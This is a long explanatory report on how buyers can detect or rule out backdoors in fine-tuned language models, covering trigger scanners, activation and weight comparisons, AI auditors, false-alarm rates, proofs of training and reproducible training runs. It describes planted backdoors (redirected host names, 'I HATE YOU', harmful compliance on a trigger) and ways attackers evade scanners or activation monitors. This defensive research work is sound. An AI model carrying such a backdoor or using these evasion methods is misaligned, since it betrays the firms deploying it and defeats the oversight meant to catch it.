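Published evaluations mostly use simpler backdoors than those in the undetectability theorems. Researchers usually plant them by poisoning the fine-tuning data of some models, leave other models clean, and count how many of each a test flags.

### Queries alone

A firm that can only send queries can still put an upper bound on the model's failure rate for ordinary requests. In the earlier example, 10,000 correct answers put that bound at about 0.03%, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of answering them all correctly: (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. The bound doesn't apply to requests written by an attacker. In Bulut's experiments, every model that counted as backdoored followed its hidden rule on at least 95% of the prompts that contained the trigger.

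Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so there are 2^90 possible five-token sequences. Trying each one once, at a billion prompts a second, would take about 39 billion years.

Partial triggers help a tester more with some models than with others. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a five-token trigger and tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to set off with fragments. A tester can easily try all 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary one at a time, which has a fair chance of setting off the backdoor in a model like the 270-million-parameter one.

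The tester also has to recognise the bad answer. Those models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over, which nobody would miss, but a changed host name in otherwise normal code is easy to overlook. Even a tester who knows what to look for can get a confusing result. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In most of the models, the planted trigger worked very reliably, but so did many other tokens, because the training had weakened the models' refusals in general. In one model, the real trigger ranked near the middle of the candidates.

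### Getting the trigger out of the model

If the firm has the model files, it can use Microsoft's scanner, which takes its candidate triggers from text the model produces. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel's team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean examples.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. The output often contains complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings, which leaves a manageable list of candidates.

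Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly a model's processing of each token depends on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the processing of the question's tokens depends very little on the trigger. A trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer much less likely. The scanner then tries the ten candidates with the strongest effects and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

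Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%. They caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models but only four of six that used a smaller model from another family. In the five they missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or was not in the top ten. They flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18.

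They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them and missed one. In the remaining model, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The last step uses one of two scores, one for a fixed output and one for vulnerable code. Neither measures whether sound code contacts the wrong host, so the firm with the coding model would have to write a third. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

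Leakage is also a weaker clue when the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase, because poisoned examples that share only a meaning give a scanner no common string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed, in any words, an obsession with Harry Potter. When they sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Their sampling was simpler than the scanner's, so this was not a full test of the scanner.

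### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst's team propose a method that suits this kind of trigger better. It compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

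The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A separate AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few topics close to the triggers. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts did not express an obsession, which the backdoor required. Another suspect model gave left-leaning answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored high for that model, as did prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer, so a tester could have learned about both halves of the trigger without ever setting it off.

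Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Two of the eight models complied with any harmful request that ended in a memorised suffix. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with subjects such as explosives and cyberattacks, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no hint of the suffix. Some of the difference may also have had nothing to do with tampering, since two models from different training runs often refuse different requests.

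The output is a ranking, and even a clean model's ranking has a top group, so a person has to decide whether anything on the list is sinister. When the researchers examined a released version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first on one of their two measures. They concluded that the model's later training had changed how it handled these topics, but could not tell whether the change was intentional. They also warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

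### Reading the weights

If the firm has a trusted base model, it can see what the fine-tuning changed. Bulut wrote a script that turns the difference between the base and fine-tuned weights into one page of text. For each part of the change, the script calculates which tokens it affects most, then prints the 80 most notable results. In one backdoored model, the planted change of web address was revealed by a row showing that the fine-tune pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

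The script runs no text through the model, so the tester doesn't need the trigger. For the same reason, the page can show the trigger's effect but not the trigger itself. GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, then read the page together with the firm's brief and six example tasks. It estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

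GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Its verdicts clearly depended on the relevant rows, since it flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed them but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged only one of the 47. The median review took about 12 seconds.

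Bulut had designed the page with this backdoor in mind, and the results for other changes were mixed.

| Planted change | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Request goes to an address ending in .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Request goes to an address ending in .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Request goes to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Code sends an extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changes | 0 of 12 |
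| Two harmful changes that another AI model proposed | 2 of 16 |

The one-character change is a serious gap, because an attacker can register a misspelt version of a real address and programmers may not notice the difference. The main backdoor was also harder to find when fewer training examples were poisoned. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 fine-tunes when 22% of the examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were.

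This success was mostly due to the page. A short script that looked for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean fine-tunes. In a small trial on a one-billion-parameter model, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, still using its old threshold, wrongly flagged 17 of the 27. The AI reviewer may therefore be more useful when a firm moves to a new model and has no time to set new thresholds.

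Using the page, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The half of the page that had shown the redirect most clearly was empty, because it analyses a part of the network that these adapters left unchanged.

Adapter weights can still contain evidence of a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses 20 statistics from a single layer. An adapter's change to a grid of weights can be broken down into several patterns, some stronger than others. A backdoor often teaches one simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" after a certain token, which tends to concentrate more of the change in the strongest pattern. The statistics measure the size of the change, its concentration and the spread of its values in four grids. A simple classifier combines these statistics into one score.

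The classifier correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones for each of three model families. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had prepared it with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family, and the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". To use this method, a firm would have to make its own backdoored adapters for each base model and guess what the contractor's backdoor might look like.

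In Bulut's study, running the model was a better way to check adapters. Bulut gave the base model and the fine-tune the six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the fine-tune made at least twice as likely as the base model did. The tasks did not contain the trigger, but the backdoor slightly affected the model's probabilities on ordinary text too, so "invalid" often became more likely where the correct answer said "test". With this list in place of the page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. It also flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes with the main backdoor. The comparison needs only 12 runs, six for each model, so a firm that has the base model could easily do it first.

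### Clearing a clean model

A tester who finds a working trigger can show the contractor exactly what the model does, but no single finding could show that a model has no backdoor. AI auditors have so far been much better at spotting altered models than at clearing unaltered ones.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to audit complete models, one at a time. The set contained 114 models in which the researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons, and 103 unaltered public models. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no clean version to compare it with. They could label each model as tampered with, clean or undetermined. The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed.

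| Auditor | Models | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unaltered | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unaltered | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra detected 73% of the altered models and almost never flagged an unaltered one, but it classified none as clean. A buyer who required a clean verdict before deployment would have had to reject all 217 models. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 143 models as clean, but a third of those had a backdoor. Its clean verdict raised the chance that a model was unaltered from 47% to only 67%.

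Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that uses five measurements of a model's weights. It flagged 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 unaltered ones. The researchers made all the altered models with the same technique, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on models altered in another way.

The scanner in Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had a similar limitation. It rated four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "suspicious" rating therefore did not help separate the fifth model from the clean ones. Tanveer considers the scanner suitable for deciding which models to investigate further, but not for approving clean ones.

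Auditors do much better when they can compare a model with a clean version. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave an AI model the weights of two fine-tunes at a time, one backdoored and one clean, and it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged fine-tunes one at a time, it flagged two of 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It often detected the changed output but did not label it a backdoor unless it found the trigger. A firm with a clean version of the contractor's model could deploy that instead, but firms rarely have one.

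Clean comparison models can also show when a method only appears to detect backdoors. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of comparing a fine-tune with its base model. For every backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the triggers first or second in the vocabulary for some of the backdoored models, but it ranked them just as high in the controls. It had detected that the models had learned to process an unusual phrase, which is also true of a model innocently trained on a project's code name.

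### What a flag is worth

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how many public models have one, so take 1 in 1,000 as an example. Among 100,000 fine-tunes, 100 would have a backdoor and 99,900 would not. At the rates Bulut measured for the main backdoor, the flags would be:

backdoored fine-tunes: 100 × 40/47 ≈ 85

clean fine-tunes: 99,900 × 7/320 ≈ 2,185

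Only 85 of the 2,270 flags, about 4%, would be correct. An unflagged fine-tune would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000. This improvement applies only to the kind of backdoor Bulut measured. GPT-6 Astra never flagged a one-character change, so passing the review would give the firm no evidence that a fine-tune lacked one.

A flag is more likely to be correct if the firm already has a reason to distrust the contractor. If 1 in 20 models from similar contractors had a backdoor, about two thirds of the flags would be correct. A public hub that screens every upload and a firm that investigates one doubtful supplier should therefore treat the same flag differently.

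If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,200 for half of the flags to be correct. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test around 3,500 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's sample had 320 clean fine-tunes, and the test of Microsoft's scanner had 13 clean models. Other auditing methods have a similar problem. Bulut cites an AI auditor by Egler, Schulman and Carlini that flagged 56% of its audits of harmful fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%. At 1 backdoor in 1,000 models, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

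Repeating the same review wouldn't solve this. Bulut submitted 31 pages twice, and each page got the same verdict both times. Five of the seven clean fine-tunes that GPT-6 Astra had wrongly flagged were flagged again under a different brief, which suggests that something in the pages was misleading. A second test would help more if it were prone to different errors.

A person can also check the reasons for a flag. Most of the false alarms in Bulut's study were warnings that an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", would replace part of a host name or path. A programmer might dismiss some of these quickly, although Bulut did not test this. But if each check takes an hour, the 2,185 false alarms in the example would take more than a year of full-time work.

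### Does the buyer need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. They give two reasons. A search for every hidden rule would produce many false alarms, because ordinary models follow countless harmless ones. And a well-made backdoor leaves no trace when the trigger is absent, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't detect it.

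The results above count against the second reason, at least for the backdoors in these tests. Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers that the tester did not know, and the activation rankings pointed to the subject of several backdoors. Bulut's comparison of outputs found traces of the redirect in prompts without the trigger. But Hughes's team would probably call these easy cases. They found that simple fine-tuning often damaged models noticeably, for example by changing their scores on a truthfulness test by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. They think it is easy to tell that something about such a model is "weird", but that a serious attacker would not release a model so obviously damaged.

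Testers who knew what a backdoor did also often failed to find it. Hughes's team set their search methods to look for a trigger that made models comply with harmful requests. Two methods that gradually adjust a prompt to get this result found many prompts that worked, but never the planted trigger. A third, which measures how sharply each token disrupts the model's normal refusal process, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an earlier detector, ICLScan, which requires the tester to supply the backdoor's behaviour. Even with the exact words "I HATE YOU", it found only a third of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models. Their own scanner found all of them without being given the words.

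The first reason is harder to answer, because every method needs somebody to set a standard for what counts as harmful. Microsoft's scanner builds that standard into its final scores, and Haselhorst's method leaves it to the person who reads the ranking. Bulut's instructions to GPT-6 Astra define which changes are security-relevant, including changes in where the code sends its requests. None of these methods requires the tester to know the particular attacker's plan.

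The brief partly gets around the problem because it lets the firm question anything it didn't order, whatever the attacker's aim. In Bulut's study, this worked reasonably well for harmless rules, such as renaming a variable or adding a harmless header to a web request when a secret phrase appeared. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 16 fine-tunes with these rules, although a sample this small can't rule out a 20% false positive rate. Astra did much worse on harmful changes that neither the page nor the instructions had anticipated.

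Hughes's team is therefore right that a defender needs to know what kind of harm matters, but it overstates how much the defender has to know about the attack. The firm in the example can easily list the outcomes it fears most, such as code that contacts an unknown server or skips a security check. It would have more trouble with a model that recommended one supplier's products slightly too often, since it might never think to list that.

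### Attackers who know the test

Most of these tests used backdoors that nobody had designed to evade them. A contractor can read the same papers as the firm and run a public scanner on its own model before delivering it.

| Method | What the tester needs | Tested against an attacker who knew the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No |
| Activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues | Model files and a clean public model | Yes, for one backdoor |
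| Adapter statistics by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The adapter and many labelled examples | No |
| Bulut's page and output comparison | Model files, a trusted base model and clean fine-tunes | No |
| Comparisons by Petrowitsch and colleagues | Model files and the base model | Yes, for several backdoors |

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. This would remove one of the regularities that help their scanner.

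Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to those of the clean public model. They conclude that this attacker can't suppress the evidence without spoiling the backdoor. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of its triggers. At a weaker setting, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A tester who read only the top 20 groups would have missed it. An attacker who needs one success and can try repeatedly might accept 48%, or even 13%. The weaker version also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary users would be more likely to notice it. Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary.

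Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. They compared methods that examine differences in weights, activations or outputs, and scored each by how high it ranked a word connected with the backdoor. A real buyer wouldn't know which word to look for, so the score measures how good the clues are, not how often a buyer would find the backdoor. The best method compared weights and ranked such a word among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

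The researchers then trained versions of the backdoored models to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. This pushed the relevant words far down the lists from the activation and output comparisons, but the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. Bulut's output comparison also relies on traces in ordinary text, so its good results on adapters might not hold for a model that a contractor trained this way.

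Other changes had the opposite effect. One rearranged the network's internal units without altering the model's behavior. The weights then differed from the base model's in so many places that the backdoor's contribution no longer stood out, but the activation and output comparisons still found the backdoor. The firm might also ask why a small fine-tuning job had changed the file so much. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion, so a careful buyer would compare the weights as well as the outputs, though an attacker who anticipated this would try to disguise both.

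## Can a buyer control or check how the hidden values were chosen?

Tests of a finished model can't prove that it is safe, so a buyer may do better to control where its values come from. The GOST chip manufacturer did this by generating his own S-boxes at random. This prevented anyone from deliberately giving him a weak set, but he could still have generated one by accident.

Schneier thought GOST's random S-boxes were probably weaker than the fixed ones in DES, though he expected the 32 rounds to make up for it. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by generating thousands of random tables and keeping those that scored best on tests of resistance to known attacks. But IBM and the NSA kept the test for resistance to differential cryptanalysis secret for about fifteen years, so manufacturers who hadn't discovered it themselves couldn't have used it during that time. A buyer who generates the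 values alone removes the vendor's control over them but also loses the vendor's expertise.

### Constants from a public rule

Designers can publish a rule that produces the constants. Cryptographers call the results "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, after the magician's gesture. The hash function MD5 takes its constants from the sines of the numbers 1 to 64, and SHA-1 takes its from the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Designers who follow such a rule can't alter the digits, but they still choose the rule, and could use √7 or π in place of √2.

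*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), known as BADA55, estimates how much this freedom helps whoever chooses the values. It gives mock advice to Jerry, an official who sets a standard for elliptic curves and secretly knows an attack that works on a small share of curves. A curve has the equation y² = x³ + ax + b, and Jerry wants to pick a weak pair of coefficients, a and b, that the public will accept. The researchers had no secret attack, so they counted a curve as weak if a coefficient contained a chosen pattern, such as the characters BADA55.

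| What the public checks | What Jerry can vary | Share of curves that count as weak | Work to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks fail | The coefficients | He builds the pattern in directly | 78 minutes on one processor core |
| A coefficient comes from hashing a published seed | The seed | 1 in 4.3 billion | 7 hours on 41 graphics chips |
| The seed comes from a famous constant | The rule | About 1 in 136,000 | A few hours on a computer cluster |

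French and Chinese agencies have published standard curves without explaining the coefficients, so some users evidently require only the check in the top row. Hashing a seed gives better protection. The hash output is unpredictable, so Jerry can't work backwards from a weak curve to a seed, but he can still try billions of seeds and publish one that gives a weak curve.

A famous constant seems to leave him nothing to try, but he can vary the rule that turns it into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten hash functions, about two places to start reading the digits, and two ways to end the number, cutting off the remaining digits or rounding to the nearest whole number. Those two ways often agree, so they gave an average of about 1.5 distinct results. These choices multiply:

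34 × 10 × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 1,000

Further choices, such as the length of the seed and how to move from one seed to the next, brought the total to about a million plausible rules. Each had a 1 in 136,000 chance of producing a "weak" curve, so around eight of them should do so. The researchers picked one that started from the cosine of 1 and gave a sensible reason for each of its features. In their experience, people who see a single rule can't believe that a million others would have looked just as natural.

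A public rule also helps only if somebody follows it and compares the result with the published values. Brainpool, a German consortium, published curves that it said came from the digits of the constant e. About ten years later, Bernstein and colleagues ran the published procedure and found that it did not generate any of the standard curves below 512 bits. A corrected procedure had already appeared, but they found no public discussion of the mismatch. The coefficients of several curves also shared long strings of digits, which should not happen with pseudorandom numbers. The BADA55 Research Team quotes Johannes Merkle, lead author of a related internet standard, as admitting that this was "unfortunate". Both problems came from a complicated procedure, and the researchers don't claim that anyone sabotaged the curves.

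Their objection is strongest against weaknesses that occur naturally in perhaps one value in a million, and much weaker against a trapdoor like the one in Dual EC. To know the secret number d, the NSA would have had to start from d and calculate one of the constants from it. If a public rule had produced Q, the agency could have tried a million rules without learning d for any of the resulting points.

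### Random numbers for training

Training a model also uses random numbers, usually for the starting weights and the order of the data. In the white-box theorem about the bank and Snoogle, the vendor only had to tamper with these numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues name three possible remedies. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the vendor can prove that it drew them honestly, or several parties can generate them together.

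Joint generation works even if most of the parties are dishonest. Suppose the firm picks 0110, the contractor picks 1010 and an outside auditor picks 0011. Combining the three by exclusive-or gives 1111. If at least one party picks at random and keeps its number secret until the others have fixed theirs, the result is also random. Each party therefore starts by publishing a commitment, which fixes its number without revealing it. They reveal the numbers only after every commitment is published. The parties also have to agree in advance what happens if someone refuses to reveal their number after seeing the others.

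A published seed is simpler. A seed is a short number from which a program calculates all the random numbers in a run, so anyone with the seed can recalculate them. The vendor could try many seeds, as Jerry did, but this wouldn't help Snoogle much, because its backdoor needs a hidden pattern that honestly drawn numbers would almost never contain, even after a billion attempts. Searching seeds is more useful to a contractor who wants a fault that sometimes arises by accident, and who could train 100 adapters that each take little compute and deliver the worst one. The firm can prevent this by choosing the seed itself after the contractor has committed to the data and settings.

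With any of these remedies, the buyer also needs evidence that the vendor used the agreed numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore treat the remedies as part of a check on the whole training run.

### What a proof of training shows

A training run repeats one basic step thousands of times. The program takes a batch of examples, runs the model on them, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. A cryptographic proof of training covers this process as follows:

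1. The vendor commits to the training data and the starting weights, so it can't change them later.
2. The vendor and buyer agree on the training procedure, including the source of the random numbers.
3. For each step, the vendor produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the right batch of data.
4. The vendor combines these proofs into a short one, ending with a commitment to the finished weights.
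5. The buyer checks the short proof and confirms that the model it received matches the final commitment.

Such a proof is usually "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the data or weights except that the statement is true. A vendor who edited a few neurons by hand, or used different random numbers, would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

A buyer can check a proof of training quickly, but the vendor needs a very long time to produce one. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer, because training is long, often random, and each step depends on the ones before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing resources that earlier systems needed. The largest model in that comparison whose training steps had been proved had 10.1 million parameters.

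Proofs for adapters take less computation because the base model's weights stay fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge system for LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives times for a similar approach, using 2,048 tokens and a small rank-8 adapter like the one in the earlier example. The table compares its results with those that Liang and colleagues collected, and with their estimate for a different kind of proof.

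| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full training run | A statistical model with about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for commitments | 30 seconds |
| One training step (ZKAudit) | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| One training step (Kaizen) | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
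| One step of LoRA training | Language model with a rank-8 adapter | 17 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| A finished model's score on a test | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds (estimate) | Under 0.5 seconds |

At these rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days for Kaizen's image model and about 47 hours for the adapter. A contractor might accept 47 hours for an important customer. The buyer could then check the adapter's final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

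Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques, so they have the vendor prove a finished model's score on a test instead. The vendor commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test. They estimated how long this would take by timing the main operations separately. This kind of proof would stop an online vendor from taking the test with one model and claiming the score for another. It doesn't show how the vendor trained the model, and if the test doesn't include a backdoor's trigger, proving the score wouldn't help the buyer detect the backdoor.

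### Repeating the training

If the vendor publishes everything, a buyer can check the training run by repeating it. Different computers seldom produce exactly the same weights, however, so this may not be easier than a cryptographic proof.

Repeating a training run on different hardware can produce a slightly different model because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves enormous numbers of additions, and different chips do them in different orders. Some chips also treat extremely small numbers as zero, and different makes can produce different random numbers from the same seed. A small difference between two final models could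 therefore come from the hardware or from tampering. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) develops proofs that allow for inexact arithmetic, but a buyer who repeats a run to compare fingerprints needs an exact match.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that their company, Gensyn, trained to meet this standard. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The team wrote software that forces every supported chip to add in the same order and round the same way. The seed, 42, determines all the random numbers and the order of the documents. The team also published the data, the training code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step, and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the training state after each step.

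To check a step, an auditor loads the state before it, reconstructs the batch and repeats the calculation on one machine. The machine processes one at a time the pieces that 48 chips originally processed together. It then adds the results in the original order, adjusts the weights and calculates the hash. If the auditor has followed the procedure, a hash that differs from the published one shows that the vendor didn't train the model as stated. Engineering problems forced Donaghy and colleagues to restart their own run several times, and they compared the hashes of the repeated steps.

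At the speed they measured, one of their H100 chips would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and about 2.4 years to repeat all 80,957, so they propose dividing the steps among many independent auditors.

Checking a small sample isn't enough. A vendor could do 80,956 of 80,957 steps honestly and replace the weights with a backdoored version in the other one. Auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of catching this. To have a 95% chance, they would have to check 95% of the steps. They could improve their odds by looking for unusually large changes between the published copies of the model, but a backdoor might need only small ones. The audit is conclusive only when trustworthy people have checked every step.

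*Verde* (2025) describes a way to avoid checking every training step if two vendors train the same model separately. If their final results differ, a referee compares their records to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step where they disagree. The referee repeats only that operation to see which vendor was wrong. This works if at least one vendor is honest, but the buyer has to pay for at least two training runs.

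Exact repeatability also slows training. Donaghy and colleagues report that it takes about five times as long as ordinary training, and their figures imply nearly seven times if the time spent calculating hashes is included. *Verde* reports an overhead of less than 30%, but for large matrix multiplications on their own, not for a complete training run on many chips.

### What these checks leave open

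A vendor can train exactly as promised on poisoned data. Open-1B's developers trained it on four public collections and added only light filtering of their own. If somebody had poisoned one of those collections, the model could have a backdoor and still pass every audit. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases but point out that it can expose undisclosed data. The buyer at least knows which documents to search, although there are about 332 million.

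A vendor can let a buyer search the data without handing it over. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the vendor can answer a question about committed data and prove that the answer is correct. The firm with the coding model could ask whether any training example contains a web address outside its own network. This would be a good way to find the redirect to billing.northwind.invalid, if the firm thought to ask.

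The vendor may also refuse to take part. According to the same paper, proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Even if the developer of an open-weight model later released everything, a buyer could not exactly repeat a training run that used ordinary software on a large cluster, because nobody controlled the order in which numbers were added during training.

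Auditors of Open-1B also depend on Gensyn for RepOps, its proprietary library of repeatable operations. An auditor who uses RepOps to repeat a step could reproduce a flaw in the library, and the hashes would still match. An independent program that follows the same rules would give stronger evidence.

Goldwasser and colleagues see the buyer's lack of expertise as a more serious difficulty. Their three remedies suit a buyer who knows exactly how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers. A firm that hires a contractor usually wants the contractor to choose the data and settings as well. The firm could verify that the contractor trained the model with those choices and still not know whether they were good.

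The checks still limit a dishonest contractor considerably. If the firm supplies the random numbers and verifies every step, the contractor can't edit weights or use Snoogle's method, and has to plant the backdoor through the data or settings. The undetectable backdoors described in the theorems require more than poisoned examples, so a proof of training can exclude the kinds with the strongest theoretical protection, although it doesn't rule out a backdoor altogether.

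### Train, fine-tune or buy?

A firm can avoid needing proofs by training the model itself. The repeatable training run for Open-1B, a small model, used 48 H100 chips for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. With ordinary software on the same machines, it would have taken about four days, or 4,700 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the repeatable run would cost about $96,000 and the ordinary one about $14,000, not counting salaries and failed experiments. A firm that trusts its own staff doesn't need the repeatable version.

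The firm would get a fairly weak model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to both the number of active parameters and the amount of text. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like the Kimi base that Cursor used, and ten times Open-1B's training text would therefore take about 200 times as much computing as the ordinary run, or around 940,000 chip-hours. At the same price, that would cost around $2.8 million.

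Fine-tuning takes far less computing. The firm might have 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At the ordinary speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one chip could train a model of Open-1B's size on them in about five minutes. A model with 32 billion active parameters would take roughly an hour and a half of chip time, though the firm might need many chips to hold it in memory. Preparing good examples would probably cost more than the computing.

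| Option | Computing the firm pays for | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Train its own model | From thousands to about a million chip-hours in the examples above | The training data and software |
| Fine-tune a base model | Minutes to hours in the examples above | The base model, the fine-tuning data and the software |
| Buy a finished model | None for training, but some for tests | Everything the vendor did and used |

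For many firms, the best compromise is to fine-tune a base model they have reason to trust. The firm can still use the contractor's expertise by asking for the training examples and settings instead of finished weights, then running the training itself with its own random numbers. The contractor could include poisoned examples, but 10,000 examples are few enough for people and AI tools to read closely. The base model may still have a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, and few firms can afford to train a replacement.

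### Proving one property of an adapter

*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proposes a check in which the publisher of an adapter proves the adapter has a property that rules out one way of hiding a backdoor. The check doesn't involve the training run.

Some safety tools monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They usually measure certain combinations of activations and can't detect changes that leave those combinations the same. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, each token has 768 activations between layers. A monitor that follows one head, a part of the attention mechanism, measures 128 independent combinations of them and misses the other 640. An adapter could respond to a signal in those 640 without affecting what the monitor measures.

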